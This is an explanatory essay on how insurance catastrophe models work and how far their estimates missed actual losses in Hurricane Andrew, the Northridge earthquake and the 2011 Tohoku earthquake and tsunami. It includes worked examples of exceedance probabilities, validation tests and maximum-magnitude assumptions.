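# How natural catastrophe models missed, from Hurricane Andrew to Tohoku, and what that implies for models of adversarial and AI catastrophes

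## How a catastrophe model produces a loss figure, and three ways to check it

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that turns a large set of possible disasters, usually hurricanes, earthquakes, windstorms or floods, into a distribution of losses for a given set of insured properties. Insurers use these models to set premiums, decide how much capital to hold and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. The three major firms in the field's early decades were AIR (founded in 1987 and now part of the data company Verisk), RMS (1988) and EQECAT (1994).

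The models exist because claims histories are short. Ten years of claims are a poor guide to the price of earthquake cover on a fault that ruptures about once a century, as British actuaries point out in *Report of the Catastrophe Modelling Working Party* (Fulcher, Archer-Lock and colleagues, 2006). Even so, insurers were slow to adopt the models, partly because the simulated losses were far larger than any on record, until Hurricane Andrew persuaded them in 1992.

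Since then, enough disasters have struck to allow simulated losses to be compared with real ones. The comparison also matters outside property insurance, because analysts try to model terrorism, cyber attacks, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence with fewer past cases to learn from and sometimes with an opponent who adapts. If hurricane and earthquake models have missed by a known amount, that amount could serve as a baseline for these other models. But "missed" can mean several things, depending on how the model calculates its figure.

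### One hurricane through five modules

Fulcher and colleagues divide a catastrophe model into a chain of five modules, and Verisk describes its current models in much the same way. We can follow one simulated hurricane through the chain.

The event module holds the event set, a list of simulated disasters, each with its physical parameters, location and annual frequency. Modellers start from the historical record and add storms that have never happened but could. One entry might be a severe hurricane that crosses the coast near a large city with a frequency of 0.008 a year, or once in 125 years.

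The hazard module calculates the physical force of the event at each site, which is wind near the ground for a hurricane and shaking for an earthquake. At one house, the simulated wind is 60 metres per second, about 134 miles an hour.

The exposure module, which Fulcher and colleagues also call the inventory, describes where the property is, what it consists of, how old it is, who uses it and what it would cost to rebuild. Rebuilding this house would cost $400,000.

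The vulnerability module gives the share of the value that the force destroys. Eberenz, Lüthi and Bresch (2021), in *Regional tropical cyclone impact functions for globally consistent risk assessments*, use a simple published curve for this. With V as the wind speed in metres per second, their starting version for the whole world is:

v = max(V − 25.7, 0) / (74.7 − 25.7)

share destroyed = v³ / (1 + v³)

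The curve gives no damage below 25.7 metres per second and a loss of half the value at 74.7. Eberenz and colleagues apply it to squares of land ten kilometres across, so applying it to one house is only an illustration. At 60 metres per second, v is 0.70 and the share destroyed is 25.5%, or about $102,000. At 50.2 metres per second, v is 0.50 and the damage is about $44,000. A wind 16% weaker does less than half the damage, so a modest error in the hazard module can become a large error in the dollar loss.

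The financial module applies the policy terms. With a deductible of 2% of the property's value, the owner pays the first $8,000 and the insurer pays about $94,000. The computer repeats these steps for every property in the storm's path, adds up the insurer's payments, and goes on to the next storm in the list.

The modelling firm supplies the event, hazard and vulnerability modules, but the property data and policy terms come mainly from the insurer, so a bad loss figure can be the insurer's fault. The figure for each storm is a mean, and the actual loss from that storm could fall anywhere in a range. Modellers call this secondary uncertainty, to distinguish it from uncertainty about whether the storm will occur.

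### From an event table to a 100-year loss

The example below shows the arithmetic with five events and invented numbers. A real event set can contain tens of thousands of events. Each loss is for one insurer's whole portfolio.

| Event | Annual frequency | Loss ($ million) | Frequency × loss ($ million) | Frequency of a loss at least this large | Annual exceedance probability | Return period (years) |
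|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 500 |
| B | 0.008 | 2,000 | 16 | 0.010 | 1.0% | 100 |
| C | 0.020 | 800 | 16 | 0.030 | 3.0% | 34 |
| D | 0.070 | 200 | 14 | 0.100 | 9.5% | 11 |
| E | 0.200 | 50 | 10 | 0.300 | 25.9% | 4 |

The average annual loss is the sum of the fourth column, $66 million. An insurer that charged less than this for the risk would expect to lose money in the long run. The median annual loss is zero, because about 74% of years bring no storm.

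The exceedance probability curve comes from adding up event frequencies, starting with the largest loss and working down. If storms arrive independently and the summed frequency down to a given loss is λ, the chance of at least one loss that large in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ for rare events. The return period is one divided by that probability. The chance of a storm costing $2,000 million or more is 1% each year, so $2,000 million is the 100-year loss. An insurer's probable maximum loss is the loss at the return period it chooses for setting its capital or buying reinsurance. The name is slightly misleading, since event A would cost two and a half times the 100-year loss.

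The curve in the table shows losses from the costliest single event of a year. Insurers also draw an aggregate curve, which shows the total loss from all events in a year. The two differ when several storms strike in one season. Reinsurance that pays out separately for each storm depends on the single-event curve.

Return periods are easy to misread. A 100-year loss has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years and a 63% chance in 100 years. Kneuer (2005), an actuary at the reinsurance broker Holborn, also warned in the talk *Using Cat Simulation Models After the Loss* that a modelled 500-year loss is not the same as the worst actual loss in 500 years. The modelled figure comes from coded property data and simplifying assumptions, while the actual loss would include every legal, economic and practical complication that came with the disaster.

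### Who reports the actual loss

The economic loss from a disaster includes all the damage, whoever bears it. The insured loss is the part that insurance pays. If an identical house next door had no insurance, the two houses together would add $204,000 to the economic loss but only $94,000 to the insured loss. In a country where few people buy cover, the gap is very large, and a model of one loss is little help in estimating the other.

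The usual source for total insured losses in the United States is Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of Verisk that, with its predecessors, has counted catastrophe losses since 1949. According to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*, the unit surveys insurers in each affected state, aims to reach companies with at least 70% of the premiums, and scales their answers up to the whole market. In Verisk's illustration, insurers with 80% of the homeowners' market report $1 billion, which becomes $1.25 billion. PCS scales commercial property losses less mechanically. In the same illustration, insurers with 58% of the commercial market report $1.3 billion, and PCS publishes an estimate of $1.6 billion instead of the $2.2 billion that straight scaling would give, presumably because a few large buildings make up much of the total and staff already know about most of them. For Japan,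 PCS polls a panel of insurers, reinsurers and funds, and Verisk describes the judgement that follows as subjective. The "actual" loss is therefore also an estimate, although in the United States it is based on claims.

PCS also takes time to settle on a loss figure. According to *PCS overview* (Mican and Gregory, 2023), staff name the event within a day or two and publish a preliminary figure about 15 days later. For larger events, they resurvey the insurers every 60 days until the figure stabilizes. This took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 for Hurricane Katrina. The longest case as of 2023 was Hurricane Irma, at 39 months. Checking a model against the figure published a month after Irma would have meant comparing it with another early estimate.

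Verisk sells catastrophe models through AIR and also owns PCS, which publishes the loss figures people use to judge those models. Mican and Gregory, both of PCS, state that PCS's operations staff have no collaborative relationship with AIR. Nothing in the method suggests otherwise, but outsiders cannot easily check this because PCS keeps its contributors' identities confidential.

### Three tests that people confuse

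The post-event test compares a modelling firm's estimate, issued days or weeks after a disaster, with the final loss. The event-set test checks whether the event set contained a disaster of the size that struck, and at what frequency. The long-run test compares the model's average annual loss, multiplied by a number of years, with what insurers paid over those years.

By the time a firm issues a post-event estimate, it knows that the storm happened and roughly where, so the frequencies in the event module hardly matter. Fulcher and colleagues describe how this works for hurricanes. About a day before landfall, the firms name the simulated storms that most resemble the real one. A few days after landfall, they issue a map of the actual winds, which insurers run against their own portfolios. Kneuer lists reconnaissance of the damage among the other inputs, so a good post-event estimate is partly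 due to the people who inspected the damage. Kneuer also warns against using one model both to price policies and to estimate claims after the storm. If the vulnerability curve is too low, the insurer will charge too little and set aside too little to pay the claims.

The event-set test is harder to score because one event can seldom refute a probability. The model failed if its event set omitted the disaster, but the case is much less clear if the set included it with a return period of 500 years. Across 50 independent regions, a 500-year loss should occur about once a decade, and the model for whichever region it strikes will appear to have failed. Fulcher and colleagues concede that frequencies at long return periods are very hard to validate against experience, while the severity of a known event is not.

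The long-run test has very little power for a single portfolio. In the invented table, the standard deviation of a single year's loss is about $313 million, against a mean of $66 million. The average over a century still has a standard error of $31 million, or 47% of the true value, and reducing that to 10% would take some 2,250 years. The error is also lopsided, because three in four 30-year records will contain neither A nor B, and the average loss in those records is about $40 million a year. An insurer with such a record would conclude that a correct model was 65% too high. Pooling many regions helps, but less than it seems to if the regional models share the same mistakes.

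A model can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the modellers left event A out of the event set, and then it happens. The firm maps the actual winds, runs them through sound vulnerability curves and estimates a loss of $4,800 million, against a final loss of $5,000 million. The post-event estimate is only 4% too low, although the event set contained no storm with even half that loss. The long-run test would not have revealed the omission beforehand either, because it lowers the average annual loss only from $66 million to $56 million, a difference far too small to detect in a century of data.

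In a real case of the opposite problem, Eberenz and colleagues compared simulated with reported economic damage for 473 storm-country pairs and adjusted the vulnerability curve for each region. They could make the simulated total match the reported total exactly, but even after calibration, only somewhat more than half of the individual storms fell within a factor of ten of the reported damage. For the Philippines, the result depended heavily on the calibration criterion. A curve fitted to match the total implied average damage of $0.8 billion a year, and one fitted to minimise the typical error per storm implied $14 billion, while the reported average was $1.1 billion. The model is global and coarse, covers only wind, and was calibrated on damage reports of uneven quality, so the size of these errors does not carry over to commercial models of Florida. The conflict between the two criteria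 does carry over, because a few very large storms dominate any total.

Florida requires two of these comparisons under separate standards. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) sets the standards for models that insurers use to justify their rates. One standard requires a model to reproduce, without bias, insurers' losses from known hurricanes, including Irma, Michael and Ian. This resembles the post-event test but is easier, since modellers may already have tuned their curves to those claims. Another requires the difference between historical and modelled average annual losses to be statistically reasonable. The historical average comes from running recorded storms through the model with recent property data, not from what insurers paid. A vulnerability curve that was too low would therefore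 lower both averages, and only the standard on known hurricanes would reveal the error. The commission also asks for modelled losses at return periods of up to 10,000 years, which no record can check.

### The ratio, and the rule of equal scope

The realised-to-modelled ratio is the final loss divided by the estimated loss. Above 1 the model was too low, and below 1 it was too high. (Eberenz and colleagues divide the other way round, so their figures need inverting before any comparison.)

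Averaging the raw ratios of actual to estimated loss gives a misleading measure of bias. Suppose a firm estimates $100 million for each of two storms, and one costs $200 million and the other $50 million. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, although the firm was wrong by a factor of two in each direction. The natural logarithms of the ratios are +0.69 and −0.69, and their mean is zero. Over many events, the mean of the logarithms measures bias, and their spread measures how wide the errors are. A model can be worse than another in either respect, and the remedies differ. The raw total still matters because wide errors cost the insurer money even when they balance on the logarithmic scale. In this example, the insurer expected to pay $200 million and owes $250 million.

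The modelled and final figures are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of loss. The PCS total leaves out uninsured and publicly owned property, homes covered by the federal flood programme, offshore energy and the insurers' own costs of handling claims. It does include flood damage that ordinary commercial and motor policies cover. Suppose a model estimates $10 billion for wind alone, and the final figure is $15 billion, of which $4 billion is insured flood. The raw ratio is 1.5, but the ratio for wind alone is 1.1. Both are useful if kept distinct. The ratio of 1.1 measures how far the model underestimated wind losses, while the ratio of 1.5 measures how far the total would exceed the expectations of an insurer who took the modelled figure for the whole bill.

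Early estimates for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 show how differences in scope complicate the comparison. Five days after landfall, Kneuer listed $9–17 billion from EQECAT, $12–26 billion from AIR and $20–35 billion from RMS, all nominally for wind only. He thought all three were low because they omitted losses such as most insured flood. They also differed from one another in scope. EQECAT's figure appeared to cover only the second of the storm's two landfalls, while RMS had included offshore rigs, which PCS does not count. The RMS range therefore covered too little flood loss to match the PCS total, but it also included rig losses that the total excluded. Simply dividing one figure by the other would have hidden both differences.

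## Hurricane Andrew and the Northridge earthquake: loss history against simulation

Hurricane Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami on 24 August 1992. Few insurers used catastrophe models then, so we can compare a simulated loss estimate for the storm with one based on the industry's experience of earlier hurricanes.

### How insurers judged hurricane risk before 1992

Most insurers worked from their burning cost, the average of their own past losses, sometimes roughly adjusted for growth. This method needs large hurricanes in the record, and the 1970s and 1980s had few. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, report that the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75% over those decades. Many of the past claims therefore came from a time when far fewer people lived on the coast.

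Many insurers did not know where the buildings they insured were. Some had once marked them with pins on maps, but Churney and Ma report that the practice largely died out by the 1970s because it was slow and there had been no large losses. Reinsurers knew even less. In Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022), people who worked in the market at the time recall judging an insurer's exposure by its total insured values in a state, or by its share of the industry's premiums. The second method would assign an insurer with 2% of the premiums $80 million of the losses from a $4 billion hurricane, whether its houses stood on the beach or 100 miles inland.

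Limits on coastal business could be just as arbitrary. In the early 1980s Karen Clark, who later founded AIR, worked for the insurer Commercial Union, which capped how much its staff could sell on the coast. She recalls in a Boston University profile (2010) that when the staff reached the cap and asked where it came from, they were told that some people in a room had picked the number.

Hurricane Hugo struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost insurers $4.2 billion, a record at the time. Clark argues in PropertyCasualty360 (2016) that Hugo made the industry more complacent. It was a Category 4 storm, in the second-highest class of wind speed, but its worst winds crossed a thinly populated stretch of coast north of Charleston. A severe hurricane therefore seemed likely to cost about $4 billion, and the industry put its probable maximum loss for a hurricane anywhere on the coast at $7 billion.

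That figure comes from Clark, who sold catastrophe models, so it needs checking. It may have originated in a study listed in the Insurance Research Council's *Research Publications*, which considered two hypothetical hurricanes costing $7 billion each, though as a scenario and not as a maximum. Other sources confirm that experts believed in such a limit, but put it somewhat higher. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998), in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida*, cite the rating agency A. M. Best, which reported that many weather experts before 1992 expected the worst case to cost insurers less than $10 billion. Stipp (1997), in *A New Way to Bet on Disasters*, attributes the same ceiling to industry experts in the mid-1980s and adds that it led most reinsurers to sell cover with no upper limit.

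### What AIR estimated for Andrew

Within hours of Andrew's landfall, AIR sent insurers a loss estimate of about $13 billion. Clark told the journalist Michael Lewis that nobody believed it. *In Nature's Casino* (Lewis 2007) reports talk from Lloyd's of London that losses could not exceed $6 billion, and says one insurance man asked how much a few mobile homes and an Air Force base could cost. PCS eventually put the losses at $15.5 billion.

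| Estimate of the insured loss | $ billion | Final loss divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's probable maximum loss after Hugo | 7 | 2.2 |
| Worst case according to weather experts before 1992 | under 10 | more than 1.5 |
| Talk at Lloyd's on the day of landfall | at most 6 | at least 2.6 |
| Press report three weeks after landfall | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| AIR, hours after landfall | 13 | 1.2 |

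Retellings usually compare the first row with the last, which is slightly unfair to the insurers because the $7 billion was a general belief about hurricanes, while AIR already knew Andrew's path and strength when it made its estimate. The fourth row is a fairer comparison. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) put the estimated insured damage at $7.8 billion, when adjusters had been in Florida for weeks. That figure does not depend on Clark's memory, and it was still only half the actual loss. Ten days later the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that one insurer had quadrupled its estimate. The company said that hurricanes had generally destroyed at most 30% to 40% of the value of insured properties, whereas Andrew was averaging 50%. The disbelief that Clark describes therefore fits the press reports of the time, and estimates based on experience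 were too low by a factor of about two both before and after the storm.

The simulation's ratio of 1.2 is harder to interpret because accounts differ on what AIR claimed, and the earliest of them appeared 14 years after the storm. Fulcher and colleagues, like Clark in 2016, write that losses "could exceed" $13 billion, which makes the figure a floor. Churney and Ma, writing for AIR, put losses "as high as" $13 billion, which makes it a ceiling. Lewis writes "$13 billion, give or take". If the figure was a floor, AIR's central estimate was higher and the model was too low by a factor of at most 1.2. If it was a ceiling, the factor was at least 1.2. "Could exceed $13 billion" is also weak evidence of accuracy, because it would have been consistent with a final loss of $25 billion. On any reading, AIR had roughly the right size of loss when most of the market did not, but one storm can't establish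 much more than that.

AIR issued the estimate two days before Andrew reached Louisiana, so the Florida loss may be the fairer comparison. Florida's insurance department put that loss at $15.0 billion, and the ratio is still 1.2.

At least two modules could have caused the shortfall. Clark warned on the day of the storm that losses would be higher if builders had ignored the building codes. Investigators later found that many had, so the vulnerability curves were probably too low for the houses there. The modeled wind speeds may also have been too low. Clark (1992) insisted in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was a Category 4 storm about as intense as Hugo, but the National Hurricane Center later raised it to Category 5.

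That November 1992 article is also the best evidence on whether AIR's event set contained such a storm, because Clark wrote it within three months of landfall. She called Andrew neither rare nor the "Big One" and said that a severe hurricane in New England could cost insurers well over $20 billion. Churney and Ma cite AIR's 1992 documentation as showing simulated Florida hurricanes that cost more than $40 billion. Clark has since given other figures for the early model's largest losses, from $30 billion in PropertyCasualty360 to $60 billion in an interview with Business Insurance 25 years after the storm. All of these figures are far above Andrew's cost, so the event set did include large enough losses, which is the only thing one hurricane can test.

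### The insurers that failed

Sources disagree on how many insurers Andrew bankrupted. The count is eight in PropertyCasualty360 (2012), 11 in Lewis and 12 in Stipp, while Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) cites a trade body's figure of 16 failures across 1992 and 1993. Lecomte and Gahagan have the best-sourced count, because they name the companies. They list nine that failed as a direct result of the storm and a tenth that failed when Florida's guaranty fund, which pays the claims of bankrupt insurers, charged the surviving companies for the cost.

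The nine failed insurers had a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of about $43 million and left more than $400 million in unpaid claims. Most were small and young, and nearly all had lost money in the year or two before the storm, so their failure is better evidence of thin capital than of what the industry believed about hurricanes. State Farm's property subsidiary, the country's largest home insurer, is better evidence of those beliefs. Stipp reports that a $4 billion loss made it insolvent until its parent company put in new capital. Counts of failed companies usually leave out rescues like this one.

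### Northridge: a claims estimate that grew fivefold

The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. It ruptured a fault that geologists had not mapped, because the fault does not reach the surface. A model that simulated earthquakes only on known faults would have omitted this earthquake, but modellers can allow for unmapped faults by also simulating some earthquakes away from the known ones.

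Fulcher and colleagues state that the modelled loss estimates for Northridge were inaccurate, but they do not say by how much or in which direction, so there is no ratio to compare with Andrew's 1.2. The error in the insurers' own estimates is much better documented. *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California* (Roth, 1998) lists the totals that PCS announced.

| Date of estimate | Insured loss ($ billion) | July 1995 figure divided by estimate |
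|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| April 1994 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| June 1994 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| August 1994 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| October 1994 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| January 1995 | 10.4 | 1.2 |
| March 1995 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| May 1995 | 11.7 | 1.1 |
| July 1995 | 12.5 | 1.0 |

These numbers came from companies with adjusters in the field, not from a model. The companies took a year to estimate the final loss as accurately as AIR had estimated Andrew's within hours. This kind of growth in a reported loss is called loss creep.

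Both the number of claims and their average size grew. In February, PCS expected 230,000 claims, or about $10,900 each. By October, insurers had received 350,000, at about $25,700 each. The Los Angeles Times' *Quake Loss Estimate Rises 25% to $9 Billion* (1994) reported PCS's explanation that homes had more damage than their owners had thought and that repair costs exceeded the deductible more often. The Los Angeles Times' *Allstate Raises Quake Estimate to $950 Million* (1994) reported that Allstate, which had first estimated $600 million, also raised its figure after engineers found hidden damage.

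The deductible magnifies the effect of such discoveries on the insurer's payment. Earthquake policies commonly had a deductible of 10%, so the owner of a house insured for $150,000 paid for the first $15,000 of damage. If an adjuster estimates $20,000 of damage and an engineer later finds $30,000, the estimate rises by half but the insurer's payment triples, from $5,000 to $15,000. A neighbour with $12,000 of visible damage has no claim unless someone finds more than $3,000 of hidden damage.

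The official total also lagged behind insurers' own estimates. In late March, four insurers' estimates already added up to slightly more than the official $2.5 billion for the whole industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Farm Increases Its Estimate of Northridge Quake Cost to $1 Billion* (1994). The Los Angeles Times' *State Farm Raises Quake Loss Tally to $2 Billion* (1994) reported that by the end of September, State Farm alone expected to pay $2 billion.

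Even $12.5 billion may be too low. A short state survey in 1996 confirmed that figure, but the California Department of Insurance later described it as an early estimate. In Insurance Journal's *10th Anniversary of Northridge Earthquake Remembered* (2004), the head of an insurers' trade group put the total at well over $15.3 billion. By that figure, the first estimate was too low by a factor of six.

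### Premiums collected and losses paid

Insurers paid more for Northridge than they had collected in earthquake premiums over the previous 80 years, as Holden (2019) notes for AIR. This is weak evidence that they had charged far too little, because so few people bought earthquake cover in earlier decades that total premiums were very small. Roth, who gives a similar comparison, warns against it for this reason and recommends comparing the loss with current premiums instead.

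AIR Worldwide puts the price of earthquake cover around 1990 at $400 a year for a $200,000 house. Roth counts about 1.9 million policies on single homes at the time of the Northridge earthquake. If $400 was typical, those policies brought in about $760 million a year. Claims under residential earthquake policies had reached $5.5 billion by early 1995, or about seven years of premiums. Whether the price was too low depends on how often such an earthquake strikes, which neither the loss nor the premium history can establish. If it strikes once in 50 years, $400 may have been enough, provided that insurers held the capital to survive an early one, but if it strikes once in five years, they were losing money from the start.

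### Why insurers adopted the models

Andrew made the simulated losses believable and, as Fulcher and colleagues point out, also changed who was in the business. Eight new reinsurers opened in Bermuda with about $4 billion of capital, according to Stipp, and they relied on models to choose and price their contracts. Two of them used half a dozen models each. Reinsurers also began to cap what they would pay for any one event.

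Reinsurers started to demand better data on buildings so that they could run the models. Clark told Business Insurance that just after Andrew, companies could supply values only by county. A few years later they could supply them by postal code, and eventually most could give the coordinates of each building. By about 2000, according to Clark, rating agencies and reinsurers required modelled losses from the insurers they dealt with. Florida used model results to design its state reinsurance fund, created in 1993, according to The Insurer's *Hurricane Andrew 30 years on*. In 1995 the state created a commission to review hurricane models.

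California still relied partly on past losses when it decided how much funding its new earthquake insurer needed. After Northridge, up to 90% of the state's home insurers stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies, because the law obliged them to offer earthquake cover with each one. The state set up its own earthquake insurer in 1996 with planned funding of $10.5 billion. According to Roth, a repeat of Northridge would have cost the new insurer about $4 billion, and its designers wanted enough for an earthquake two and a half times as large.

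The models had still faced very few real tests. Reinsurers admitted to Stipp in 1997 that no model had yet predicted losses correctly over many years. They argued that a model can be wrong about the size of every loss and still rank the risks properly, which is enough to pick the better contracts. That is true as long as the error is about the same for every region and type of building, but a company also needs the right loss sizes to decide how much capital to hold. If every simulated loss is half what it should be, the company will rank its risks correctly but hold only half the capital it needs.

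The models' estimates also differed from one another. Lewis reports three estimates of what insurers would lose if the 1926 Miami hurricane struck again in 2007: $63 billion from EQECAT, $80 billion from AIR and $106 billion from RMS. The highest was 1.7 times the lowest. Clark complained in 2010 that insurers used these blunt tools as if they were precision instruments, although by then she had sold AIR and was running a rival firm.

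In 1998, Lecomte and Gahagan called the models "unproven" and expected the next major hurricanes to test them. The industry had already revised its damage curves to allow for what Andrew had revealed about poor construction and the price of repairs, so Andrew could no longer be used to test them. No hurricane cost American insurers as much again until 2005.

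## An earthquake larger than the model allowed: Tohoku 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 struck on a fault that seismologists had studied for decades, unlike the Northridge earthquake, which struck on one that nobody had mapped. The 2011 fault lies along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath north-eastern Japan at about 8 centimetres a year. Modelling firms had simulated earthquakes on this fault, but none as large as the magnitude 9.0 that occurred. The earthquake and its tsunami killed about 18,000 people along the Tohoku coast, and Swiss Re's *From peril to system* puts the economic loss at around $210 billion.

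### How modellers choose the largest earthquake

An earthquake's magnitude depends on its seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that breaks and the average distance it slips. With the moment in newton metres:

moment = stiffness × area × slip

magnitude = ⅔ × (log₁₀ moment − 9)

A modeller who decides how much of a fault can break at once has therefore more or less decided the largest possible magnitude.

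The Japanese government's earthquake research committee divided the trench into six segments. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011), an article for AIR, reports that the committee set maximum magnitudes of up to 8.3 in the north and below 7.5 in the south. It assumed neighbouring segments could break together only off Miyagi, where two had done so before. In 2011 five segments broke together, over an area about 450 kilometres long and 150 wide. If the rock has a typical stiffness of 40 gigapascals, a 5-metre slip over a fifth of that area gives a magnitude of 8.3, and a 12-metre slip over the whole area gives 9.0.

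The RMS engineers Tabucchi and Grossi, in *2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake Catastrophe Modeling Response*, state that the maximum credible magnitude for this part of the trench was 8.3. Cotality's *10 years later* (2021) gives 8.5 as the maximum in the Japanese government's model. The energy ratio between two earthquakes is 10^(1.5 × the difference in magnitude), so the 2011 earthquake released about 11 times the energy of a magnitude 8.3 and about 6 times that of an 8.5. (Cotality puts the second ratio at around 20, which does not fit the standard formula.)

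The committee relied mostly on past earthquakes to choose the segments and their maximum magnitudes. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar describe the record of large earthquakes as complete since 1600. It contains 78 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more on the trench, of which 21 reached 7.5 and four reached 8. Seismologists usually describe such counts with the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, and b is usually close to 1, which makes earthquakes ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. With a b of 1, the 78 earthquakes imply a magnitude 9 about once in 530 years. A larger b that fits both the 78 and the four implies one in about 2,000 years. Both frequencies are above zero, and a model gives zero only if the modeller chooses a maximum magnitude below 9 and cuts the law off there.

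A four-century record is too short to show where the cut-off belongs. In *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, Stein, Geller and Liu (2012) describe a simulation of 10,000 earthquake histories, each half as long as the average interval between the largest earthquakes. In 46% of them, no such earthquake occurred, so an observer would have set the maximum too low. Nearly all the others contained exactly one, which made the largest earthquakes look twice as frequent as they were. In *Tohoku earthquake*, Kagan and Jackson (2011) estimate that a magnitude 9 earthquake strikes off Tohoku about every 350 years, while Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar assume an interval of 1,000 years or less. The Japanese record may therefore cover less than half an interval or slightly more than one.

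### Evidence that the maximum was too low

Plate motion provides a check independent of the historical record. If the plates were fully locked, the area that broke in 2011 would build up enough strain for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake every 13 years. But the whole trench had produced only four earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in four centuries. Either the plates were creeping past each other without earthquakes, or the fault was storing strain for a much larger one.

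Seismologists who counted past earthquakes favoured creep, because those earthquakes accounted for at most a quarter of the plate motion. But by the mid-2000s, several GPS studies had found that the plates were between 25% and 100% locked, and that the Miyagi segment, where the 2011 earthquake began, was strongly locked. Shen-Tu had co-written a 1996 study whose results were consistent with about 50% locking. He and Mahdyiar explain that before the earthquake, these results seemed too uncertain to include in hazard models.

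A 1980 theory also supported a low maximum. According to Stein and colleagues, it held that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur only where young seafloor sinks quickly, and the seafloor at the Japan Trench is among the oldest in the world. In December 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed a maximum of about 8. Researchers who re-examined the theory with better data no longer found the pattern. It had appeared because magnitude 9 earthquakes are so rare that most trenches had not had one since the seismometer was invented.

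Geologists had also found deposits from a tsunami that flooded the Tohoku coast in 869, during what is now called the Jogan earthquake. Before 2011, these deposits were better evidence for a large tsunami than for a magnitude 9 earthquake. A 2001 study of them estimated a magnitude of 8.3, which was below RMS's maximum. RMS's *Estimating Insured Losses from the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* (2011) says in a footnote that the Jogan earthquake may have reached magnitude 9, but RMS based this on how closely the flooded area resembled the area flooded in 2011.

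Kagan and Jackson's argument is more general. They balance the strain that plate motion builds up against the strain that earthquakes release. Given the number of moderate earthquakes and the slope of the Gutenberg-Richter law, only one upper magnitude balances the two. They treat it as a "corner" magnitude, above which earthquakes quickly become rarer than the law implies, rather than as a hard maximum. For every major subduction zone (a boundary where one plate sinks beneath another), the corner magnitude comes out between 9.0 and 9.7, and the differences between zones are not statistically significant. Much of this was in print by 2004. However, the result is sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the assumed width of the locked zone, for example, changes the corner magnitude by about 0.6.

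### Whether the earthquake was foreseeable

In April 2011, PropertyCasualty360 reported on a webcast at which representatives of AIR, EQECAT and RMS all called the earthquake unprecedented, unexpected or a surprise. The article described it as a seismological "black swan". Yet an EQECAT geologist also put the chance of a magnitude 9 somewhere in the world at 4.6% a year, or about one every 20 years. Kagan and Jackson analyse 18 zones corresponding to the major subduction zones. If EQECAT's rate is split equally among them, each zone would have a magnitude 9 about every 400 years. The Tohoku coast is only part of one zone, so its rate would be lower, but there was no good reason to set it to zero.

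Stein and colleagues think there have been too many such surprises to call them black swans, citing the earthquakes in Sichuan in 2008 and Haiti in 2010, both in places that hazard maps had marked as fairly safe. The Japanese government's 2010 map put the chance of very strong shaking in the affected area below 0.1% in 30 years, or less than once in 30,000 years. The shaking came within two years. Stein's co-author Robert Geller, of the University of Tokyo, had already called for the government to discard the map and the methods behind it. According to Science 2.0's summary of his argument, he thinks the disaster was foreseeable in a general way, though its time, location and magnitude were not.

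Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012), in *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard*, replied that these critics confuse the occurrence of earthquakes with the hazard from shaking. A hazard map gives the probability of a certain strength of shaking at each site, so a deadly earthquake in a low-hazard area does not by itself refute it. Stein and colleagues partly agree. They acknowledge that looking only at places where large earthquakes struck biases the comparison against the maps, and that even a full appreciation of the GPS data would not have revealed the size or timing of the next earthquake. But it is hard to attribute the method's failures to bad luck when nobody has checked how often it fails. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, object that the method has never passed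 an objective test, although insurers use it to set earthquake premiums.

The reply by Hanks and colleagues defends hazard maps better than it defends catastrophe models, because an event set has to specify the earthquakes themselves. Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar offer a more relevant defence, arguing that without a historical example, any frequency for a rupture of several segments would have been very subjective. That is true, but a frequency of zero was also subjective. Suppose a modeller in 2010 had given a 20% probability to the view that the trench produces a magnitude 9 earthquake every 500 years, and 80% to the view that it never does. The event set would then have included the earthquake with a frequency of 0.0004 a year, or once in 2,500 years. This would hardly have changed the 100-year loss, but it would have shown insurers what they could lose in such an earthquake. The published evidence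 was strong enough to justify including the earthquake, though not to estimate its frequency confidently.

### The tsunami that the models left out

The models also left out the tsunami. Robert Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, told PropertyCasualty360 that this was because the government had spent heavily on sea walls that people expected to hold, and because the main concern was Tokyo Bay, where modellers thought a tsunami would not be a significant problem. He added that Japan had last recorded a tsunami of this size 1,100 years earlier. But tsunamis were a known danger on that coast, where one killed more than 26,000 people in 1896, according to Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar.

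The sea walls and the event set both assumed too low a maximum magnitude. Stein and colleagues explain that engineers designed the tsunami defences for the largest earthquakes in the official forecasts. The highest point a tsunami reaches on land is typically about twice the distance the fault slips. In the worked example above, a magnitude 8.3 with 5 metres of slip would produce a tsunami of about 10 metres, the height of many of the walls. The magnitude 9.0 with 12 metres of slip would produce one of about 24 metres. Anyone who accepted the low maximum had reason to trust the walls, and therefore less reason to model tsunami damage.

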